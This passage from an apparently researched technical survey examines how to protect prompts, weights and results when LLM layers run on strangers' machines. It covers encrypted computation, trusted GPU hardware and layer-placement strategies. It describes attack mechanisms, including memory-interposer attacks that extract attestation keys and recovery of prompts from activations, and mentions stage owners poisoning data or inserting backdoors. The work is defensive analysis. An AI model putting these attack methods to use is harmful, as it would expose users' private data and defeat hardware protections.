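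Kanpak and Unat's system also chooses each token under encryption, so the user can go offline until the answer is ready. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds. Each new token took another 544 seconds, nearly three quarters of which went to 1,072 bootstraps. Having the user's machine decrypt the scores and choose the token would have saved only 2.2% of the server's time.

Progress has been quick for BERT-sized models. You et al. ran BERT-Base, an older model with about 110 million parameters, on one A100 and cut the time by a factor of 24.5 compared with the figure reported for an earlier system a year before. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports 25.7% lower latency than SIGMA on BERT-large. But according to Das et al., the largest model run under full cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024. They project that SIGMA's method would take about two minutes per token for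 a 70-billion-parameter model and require 1.4 terabytes of keys. An unprotected model of that size takes tens of milliseconds per token.

A pipeline of home machines would be slower than most of these figures suggest. PUMA exchanges 2.1 GB per token, which takes almost three minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. BumbleBee's 5.6 GB would take seven and a half minutes. The unprotected four-stage Llama pipeline sends about 8 KB per token across each boundary.

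Homomorphic encryption avoids this constant exchange. You et al. used it to process the 128-token prompt in 133 seconds on one RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. Splitting the layers across four such machines would not shorten the wait for one prompt, because each stage must finish before the next can begin, but the pipeline could work on several prompts at once.

### Encrypted training

Cryptographic training has so far reached only small models or small parts of the job. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with about 355 million parameters, by training small LoRA adapters in its last eight layers. The data owner ran the earlier layers locally. All later computation, including the backward pass and the weight updates, used secret shares.

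Training a model to classify film reviews from 16 examples per class took 150 steps. The two parties each exchanged 3.9 terabytes of data, which took 2.5 hours on a fast local network and 27.7 hours on a simulated 200-megabit connection with a 40-millisecond round trip. The trained model classified 86.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 86.7% after unprotected training. Training on longer restaurant and business reviews from Yelp would have taken 126 hours over the slow connection.

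To round the result of each multiplication, the two parties shorten their shares separately, which very occasionally makes the result wrong by about four billion. Each training step involves millions of these operations, so between a tenth and a half of the steps contained an error, depending on the length of the text. The protocol detects those steps by their enormous gradients and discards them without either party learning which they were. On one task with 38 corrupted steps, the model reached 65.7% accuracy when they were discarded and 52.7%, close to guessing, when they were kept.

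Xie and colleagues did this because earlier protocols showed the data owner some intermediate results. They could build a copy of the provider's adapter from the activations for one batch of 32 examples, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. Activations can therefore reveal private weights as well as private text.

Frery and colleagues used homomorphic encryption to fine-tune the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The data owner's machine keeps the LoRA adapters and computes attention and the other non-linear functions. It sends encrypted vectors to an untrusted server, which multiplies them by the public weights and returns the encrypted results. The server cannot read the text or the adapters, but the data owner's machine must stay connected and do part of the computation for every layer.

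One encrypted training step on 16 tokens took 57 minutes and 38 seconds on a laptop's RTX 4060. The encrypted run matched an unencrypted one over its first five steps. Frery and colleagues tested longer training, of 2,500 steps, only without encryption. At the measured speed, 2,500 encrypted steps of 16 tokens would take 100 days on one such GPU, and that is still far less training than a language model needs from scratch. They expect the work to spread well over many machines.

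### Protocols that detect cheating

Secret shares keep an activation private, but they make it easy to alter. If machine B in the earlier example adds 5 to its first output, the result changes from 26 to 31, and neither A nor the data owner can tell. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume that every party follows the protocol. Only four protect against parties that don't, and the assumptions of the other three are unclear.

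One remedy is to give every secret a check value, which is the secret multiplied by a key α that none of the machines knows. The machines hold shares of the check value as well as the secret. If α is 8, the check value for 26 is 208 (ignoring the wrap-around). A cheater who adds 5 to the secret would have to add 40 to the check value, which it can't work out without α. Protocols in the SPDZ family use this method and stop when a check fails.

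*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) compared the same calculation for a small image network with and without such checks. The checks increased the time from 183 to 586 seconds and communication from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. The calculation tested how well the network resists altered images, so the ratios may differ for a language model.

Protocols with three or four parties can use more efficient checks if most of the parties are honest. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) cites several, including Falcon, which uses three parties, and Tetrad and Fantastic Four, which use four. It also cites protocols, such as Muse, that protect a server from a dishonest client, but these wouldn't help a data owner who distrusts the server.

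The homomorphic systems of Fan and colleagues and of Frery and colleagues also rely on the server to compute correctly. A dishonest server could skip layers and return a valid ciphertext of the wrong answer. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle expose this, but it would add a second very slow method to the first.

### Protected areas of a chip

A trusted execution environment is a protected area in which a processor runs a program while keeping its memory unreadable to everyone else, including the machine's administrator. The processor decrypts data as it reads it from the memory chips and encrypts it again before writing it back. Intel's SGX protects individual programs in areas called enclaves, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

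Before sending any data, the data owner needs to know that the protected area is real and runs the right program. Attestation is meant to establish this.

1. The processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded.
2. It signs the hash with a key that only genuine chips should hold, together with a fresh encryption key for the program.
3. The data owner checks the signature against the maker's certificates and compares the hash with that of the expected software.
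4. If both match, the data owner encrypts the data with the program's key, so that only the protected area can read it.

In a pipeline, this could address all three risks. The stage's owner couldn't read activations or copy weights, and a stage that skipped layers or added a backdoor would have a different hash. The software still has to be free of exploitable bugs.

Early enclaves ran only on ordinary processors, which are slow at large matrix multiplications. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh addressed this in *Slalom* (2019), which introduced the division of a neural network's work between an enclave and an untrusted GPU. The enclave adds a random mask r to its activations x, and the GPU multiplies the masked numbers by the weights. The enclave then removes the effect of the mask:

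(x + r)W − rW = xW

In Slalom, the enclave checks the GPU's multiplications with the same random-vector test that many proof systems build on, and computes the non-linear functions itself. On image networks, this processed 4 to 11 times as many images per second as running everything in the enclave. But the enclave must calculate rW, the product of the weights W and the random mask r that hides the input from the GPU, in advance. It must recalculate rW whenever the weights change, so the method suits inference better than training.

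GELO, which mixes tokens with a secret matrix, derives from this idea, as does the system in *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025). That system combines an Intel enclave with ordinary A100 GPUs and replaces some of the user's words at random. Its threat model excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or patterns of memory access.

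### Confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs

With the H100, Nvidia extended protected execution to the GPU, so large models no longer need Slalom's division of work. The GPU works with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. Each provides its own attestation, and they encrypt the data that travels between them. The H100 leaves data in its own memory unencrypted but blocks outside access to it. This memory is in the same package as the GPU chip, where it is hard to tap.

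Trusted hardware causes only a small slowdown when a model runs on one GPU. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests, and almost none for the largest model and long texts. Nearly all of the delay came from moving data between the CPU and the GPU. Some of the team worked for Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, but Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found a similar slowdown of 4% to 8% in *Confidential LLM Inference*.

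Training on several protected GPUs can be much slower, because they must encrypt the large amount of data they exchange. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), Lee, Wang and colleagues trained models on four such GPUs, using data parallelism inside a data centre. A training step took 8 times as long on average as without protection, and 41.6 times as long in the worst case. In a pipeline over home connections, the extra delay would probably be small compared with the time the messages already take.

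When a pipeline spans several machines, the data owner has to check the attestation of every machine that might handle the activations, including replicas and late replacements. The stages also need encrypted links that end inside the protected areas, not in the host's ordinary software. A single compromised stage is enough to expose the prompts. If 1% of the machines were compromised and the network assigned machines to stages at random, a 20-stage pipeline would have an 18% chance of including at least one compromised machine.

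Nvidia offers confidential computing on data-centre and some professional GPUs but not on its GeForce gaming cards. Most of the contributed machines in Agora's May 2026 run had consumer GPUs, so requiring attestation would have excluded most of them.

### Physical attacks by the machine's owner

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. The attacks exploit a compromise made in current designs to protect more memory. The first version of SGX could detect when someone replaced data in memory with an older copy, but it could protect only a small amount of memory. Newer designs protect hundreds of gigabytes but lack that check. Their encryption is also deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

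| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Readable and writable SGX memory; a way around AMD's attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a program in an AMD protected machine |

Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory, to secretly redirect memory addresses while the machine is running. The processor then decrypts protected data for the attacker or accepts data the attacker has substituted. The interposer behaves normally when the machine starts, so it passes the checks that Intel and AMD had added against an earlier attack of this kind.

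The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks record the encrypted traffic instead. The attacker makes the processor sign something and watches which ciphertexts repeat. Identical ciphertexts mean identical data, so the attacker can use the repeats to work out the intermediate steps of the signature, and from those the secret key.

TEE.fail is the attack most relevant to current GPUs because it works on DDR5, the memory in the newer servers that host them. With an extracted Intel key, an attacker can forge the attestation of the protected virtual machine that Nvidia's system relies on. TEE.fail shows that the attacker can then run an AI workload with no protection while the user's checks pass as if the machine were genuine and protected. The attack doesn't require opening the GPU or breaking its encryption.

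Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan to release a fix. Nvidia said that physical controls reduce the risk to its GPUs. Those answers are reasonable when a large cloud provider runs the servers, because it keeps them behind locked doors and would lose customers if its staff were caught fitting interposers.

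They don't help when the data owner distrusts the machine's owner. A volunteer or paid stranger can open the case at home and repeat the attack for as long as it takes to succeed. The attacks also require control of the operating system, which the machine's owner already has but an outside intruder would first have to obtain. The attacker needs to succeed only once, since a single extracted key can sign attestations for any number of unprotected machines until the maker discovers the theft and revokes the key.

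## Deciding which machines hold which layers

If a machine's owner can defeat the chip's protection, a data owner or network organiser can still limit what that machine receives by choosing which machine runs which layers and which machines each batch passes through. These choices don't change the computation, so the model gives the same answers, and they require no cryptography or special chips. They change only who can read the data, copy the weights or alter the results.

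### Keeping the first and last stages

The simplest rule is that the data owner runs the first and last stages of the pipeline. Lu and colleagues assume that these stages are trustworthy because whoever runs them already has the training text and labels. Dolatabadi and colleagues ran experiments in which honest machines held the first layer and the last two. They also give a reason unrelated to privacy, which is that a stranger running the first stage could poison the training data and one running the last stage could alter the labels. Checks on the messages between stages would miss both attacks, because neither requires tampering with those messages.

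Under this rule, no stranger's machine receives the raw text, the labels or the model's output. The middle stages still receive activations, and activation gradients during training, which are enough to recover most of the text. The split fine-tuning that Chen and colleagues attacked had this layout. If the weights are open, the owner of the last remote stage can also download the remaining layers, run them and see which tokens the model favours.

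The data owner needs enough memory for the local layers. These are the sizes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama at two bytes per weight.

| What the data owner keeps | Weights held locally |
|---|---|
| Embedding layer and output head | 2.1 GB |
| The same, plus the first five layers | 4.3 GB |
| The first and last of four equal stages | 9.1 GB |

The last option amounts to more than half the model. A machine with that much memory could hold all the weights at one byte each, in about 8 GB, so its owner would not need strangers' machines. The rule makes more sense for larger models with many stages, where the two ends are a small share of the model.

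All the data also has to pass through the owner's internet connection. For a 1,000-token prompt, the owner sends 8 MB of activations to the second stage. Another 8 MB comes back if the owner runs the last few layers, but only the final token's vector, about 8 KB, has to come back if the owner runs just the output head. In training, gradients cross both boundaries too, so fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would move about 164 GB in each direction without compression. That takes more than three and a half hours at 100 megabits per second.

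### Whether a few more local layers help

A data owner could keep several early layers locally as well as the embedding layer, in the hope that deeper activations reveal less. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, tested this on the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B using an optimisation attack, as Dong and colleagues did. With five local layers and no other defence, over 99% of the tokens the attack recovered were correct.

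To make the effect of depth visible, they then weakened the attack by setting half of the activations to zero. The table gives the share of recovered tokens that were correct.

| Local layers | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 92.9% | 96.9% |
| 6 | 86.1% | 93.8% |
| 7 | 77.7% | 86.8% |

The attacker could read most of the prompt even when the user's machine held a quarter of the model and half the activations were missing. Larger models tended to leak more. The attack on Qwen3-8B took about seven minutes per prompt on one gaming GPU.

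Fan and Wang suggest that recovery falls with depth because each layer discards some information and the search becomes harder. The token-matching results suggest that the harder search is the main reason, since that attack doesn't work backwards through the layers and barely weakens with depth. Keeping a few more layers local, at about 0.44 GB each, therefore adds very little privacy for a model with open weights.

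The layers that run on the user's machine could help more if their weights were secret, but an open network has to give those layers to every user. According to Luo and colleagues, the Petals design lets the same person run both the user's layers and a remote stage. That person can train a token classifier without knowing the weights of the user's layers.

### Random assignment and the honest majority

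Even if trusted machines hold the first and last layers, attackers could gather in a middle stage. If they could choose their positions, four malicious machines would make up half of a stage with eight replicas. SENTINEL's statistical checks need honest machines to outnumber malicious ones in every stage, so the network assigns machines to stages at random.

Dolatabadi and colleagues give a condition under which this works. Let p be the number of stages, d the number of replicas in each, and b the total number of malicious machines. With probability at least 1 − ε, every stage has fewer than d/2 malicious machines if

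b ≤ dp/2 − p√((d/2) · ln(p/ε))

The proof treats each machine as malicious with probability q = b/(dp), independently of the others. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a random count strays from its average, then puts the chance that a given stage lacks an honest majority at no more than

exp(−2d(1/2 − q)²)

Multiplying by p covers all the stages. Setting the result equal to ε and solving for b gives the condition.

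The main SENTINEL experiments used 16 stages of eight replicas. With this layout and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 64 − 87 = −23. The number of malicious machines cannot be negative, so the condition guarantees nothing. Each stage needs at least 16 replicas before the condition allows even one malicious machine. With 100 replicas per stage, the condition becomes useful, allowing about 492 of the 1,600 machines (31%) to be malicious.

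The condition is cautious, since one malicious machine obviously can't outnumber seven honest ones. A direct calculation is more informative. If each machine is malicious with probability 25%, a stage of eight has four or more malicious machines 11.4% of the time. The chance that this happens in at least one of 16 stages is

1 − (1 − 0.114)¹⁶ ≈ 86%

The table gives the same probability for other cases, always with 16 stages.

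| Malicious machines | 2 replicas | 8 replicas | 16 replicas | 100 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 0.6% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 97% | 8% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 25% | over 99.9% | 86% | 36% | about 0.0001% |
| 33% | over 99.9% | 99% | 87% | 0.5% |

Random assignment protects a small network only when attackers are rare, because otherwise some stage is likely to lack an honest majority. The SENTINEL experiments did not test this risk, because they placed a fixed number of malicious machines in each attacked stage, such as two or three out of eight, so every stage had an honest majority. If the experimenters had chosen a quarter of the machines at random to be malicious, most runs would have had at least one stage without the honest majority that the defence assumes.

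Trusted machines help only modestly. If honest machines hold the first layer and the last two, 13 stages remain at risk and the 86% falls to 79%. If the organiser instead runs one of the eight replicas in every stage, and a quarter of the remaining machines are malicious, the figure falls to 69%. Dolatabadi and colleagues recommend keeping a trusted replica in each stage anyway, so that training can continue when volunteers leave.

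### Fake identities

These calculations assume a fixed share of malicious machines, but an attacker can raise that share by registering under more names. If registration is free, one person can register more fake machines than there are honest participants, and random assignment will spread the fake machines through every stage.

Long and colleagues would require each participant to prove that they have at least one machine able to run a stage. The network would have to test all the identities at the same time, because otherwise one GPU could be used to pass the test for several of them in turn. The test makes identities more expensive, but perhaps not enough to stop an attacker. At the $1.21 an hour that Dolatabadi and colleagues quote for a rented GPU, 32 machines cost about $39 an hour. An attacker who added them to 96 honest machines would control a quarter of the resulting 128-machine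 network. Controlling a quarter of a 1,600-machine network would cost over ten times as much, and the attacker would almost never win a majority in any stage.

Reassigning machines repeatedly creates a different problem, because each round gives an attacker another chance to copy a stage's weights and, in a private fine-tuning run, to see the data at a new depth. Suppose an attacker controls 1% of the machines and each stage has five replicas. By the formula of Long and colleagues, the chance that the attacker has held a particular stage at least once is 5% after one round of assignment, 39% after ten and over 99% after 100.

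One suggested remedy is to confine all of a participant's machines to a single stage. This makes it harder for the participant to collect the whole model, but it puts the stage's honest majority at risk, because a participant with four machines could then take half of an eight-replica stage. A network that needs both protections would also have to limit how many machines each participant can have in a stage. A participant can get around either rule with fake identities, since the network can't tell that the machines belong to the same person.

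### Sending each batch along a random route

SWARM also randomises the data's path, so a malicious replica affects only some of the batches from each source. If the network bans it, other replicas take over its work, so Dolatabadi and colleagues expect little loss of speed in a network with plenty of machines. Their test of SENTINEL on SWARM measured detection and training loss, but not how much private data each machine could read.

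Random routing spreads privacy exposure across more users without reducing the average number of prompts exposed. Suppose the owner of one of the eight replicas in a stage tries to read users' prompts. With fixed routes, an eighth of users send every prompt through that machine and the rest send none. With random routes, every user sends it about one prompt in eight, and after 20 prompts, 93% of users have exposed at least one. Fixed routes suit users who would rather take a one-in-eight chance of exposing every prompt than be almost certain to expose some.

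Random routing compares less favourably when the same data passes through repeatedly. If a company fine-tunes a model with ten passes over its records, random routing exposes about 74% of the records to the curious replica at least once. If each record always takes the same route, the figure stays at 12.5%. A long chat raises the same issue if the user's software resends the whole conversation with each message.

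SWARM's relays, called trainers, add another party that the data owner must trust, because whoever runs them can try to recover the text from activations at any depth in the model. Dolatabadi and colleagues propose that the network's coordinator run the trainers, which suits verification but means that the data owner must trust the coordinator too.

### Private groups of known machines

People or institutions that trust one another can run the whole pipeline themselves, as the Petals package page recommends for sensitive data. The machines still receive readable activations, but their owners are known and may be bound by a contract or answer to an employer.

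*Trust-Aware Routing for Distributed Generative AI Inference at the Edge* (Nguyen and Elmroth, 2026) describes an imaginary city that requires residents' data to stay on city-controlled machines. A resident's phone is too weak to run a large model, so it assembles a pipeline from city machines to process location history, tax status and biometric data. The rule makes one organisation responsible for every stage, but that organisation can read everything.

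The main limit is the number of machines a group can find. A 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight needs 140 GB, which barely fits on six gaming GPUs with 24 GB each. If the weights were rounded to four bits, the model would fit on two. That is realistic for a university department or a small firm using an existing model, but training a large model from scratch needs far more hardware. An intruder who takes over a member's machine also sees the same data a curious stranger would.

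### Reputation and deposits

An open network can instead favour machines with a good record. Nguyen and Elmroth propose a system called G-TRAC, in which a stable central machine gives every participant a trust score r between 0 and 1, based on past performance. If failures are independent, a route through K machines succeeds with a probability equal to the product of their scores. G-TRAC excludes machines below a minimum score τ, which keeps the risk of failure to at most

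1 − τᴷ

With a minimum of 0.95, the limit is 19% for a route through four machines and 56% for a route through 16. Lowering the limit to 5% for 16 machines requires a minimum of about 0.997, which means long pipelines need participants with almost perfect records.

Among the machines that qualify, the user's device looks for the route with the lowest total cost, where each machine's cost is

expected delay + (1 − r) × timeout

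With a timeout of two seconds, a machine that takes 0.1 seconds and has a score of 0.90 counts as taking 0.3 seconds. A slower machine that takes 0.2 seconds but has a score of 0.99 counts as taking 0.22 seconds, so it ranks higher. In tests on ordinary devices, G-TRAC completed more requests and kept working when machines failed. Choosing a route typically took less than a millisecond.

These scores measure only reliability, so a curious owner whose machine does its work correctly can record every prompt and still earn a perfect score. The system favours fast and reliable machines, so it may even send such an owner more traffic. When a machine fails, G-TRAC can replace it with another that holds the same layers and run the request again, which exposes the prompt to one more party. A malicious owner can also behave well until the score is high, then tamper with a few chosen requests.

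*IslandRun* (2025) proposes using trust scores to choose which device handles a whole request. It reports no experiments and warns that giving a compromised server the highest score "creates a false sense of privacy".

Deposits work similarly. Each participant locks up money and loses it if a check catches them cheating. This makes fake identities more expensive and discourages free-riders, but it also discourages volunteers who can't afford the deposit. Deposits do little to stop curious owners from copying activations, because copying leaves no trace for a check to find, and the owners get their money back when they leave.

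### Algorithms that place layers to limit leakage

Some researchers treat placement as an optimisation problem, with a limit on how much information any one machine may obtain. In *RL-DistPrivacy*, Baccour, Erbad and colleagues (2022) studied image-recognition networks spread over small devices such as surveillance cameras. Each layer of such a network produces feature maps, which are grids that each show where a particular pattern appears in the picture.

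Baccour and colleagues assume that every device except the camera may try to reconstruct the picture. An attacker doesn't know the earlier layers, but can train a second network to turn the feature maps it receives back into images. *DistPrivacy* (2020), an earlier version of the work, tested this attack on four networks and datasets, including handwritten digits, faces and cars. They found that splitting a network by whole layers, as a pipeline does, made it highly vulnerable. Giving each device only some of a layer's feature maps made reconstruction much harder, even near the start of the network.

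The placement algorithm works within these limits:

- The camera runs the first layer itself, so no other device receives the original picture.
- No device may receive more feature maps from a layer than the chosen privacy level allows.
- Each device has limited memory and computing power.

Within those limits, the algorithm looks for the placement with the shortest delay. Finding the best one takes too long for live requests, so Baccour and colleagues trained a system by trial and error to choose placements quickly. They report that it achieved more than 70% of the performance of the best placement. The method doesn't reduce the network's accuracy and requires little computation from the camera, but it needs more communication than splitting by layers. The privacy limit also applies to each device separately, so owners who pool their feature maps could exceed it.

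The idea doesn't carry over directly to language models. Dividing the entries of each token's vector among machines would be a form of tensor parallelism, which gives every machine the full activations. Cascade, which divides the tokens instead, is closer to the idea but works poorly over home connections.

In principle, an organiser could still cut the model after layers that better resist reconstruction. Fan and Wang measure how strongly a small change in a layer's output affects an attacker's estimate of its input, and they find that some layers resist reconstruction much better than others. They use the measure to design better noise, not to choose where to cut, and a cut that hinders their optimisation attack might do nothing against token matching.
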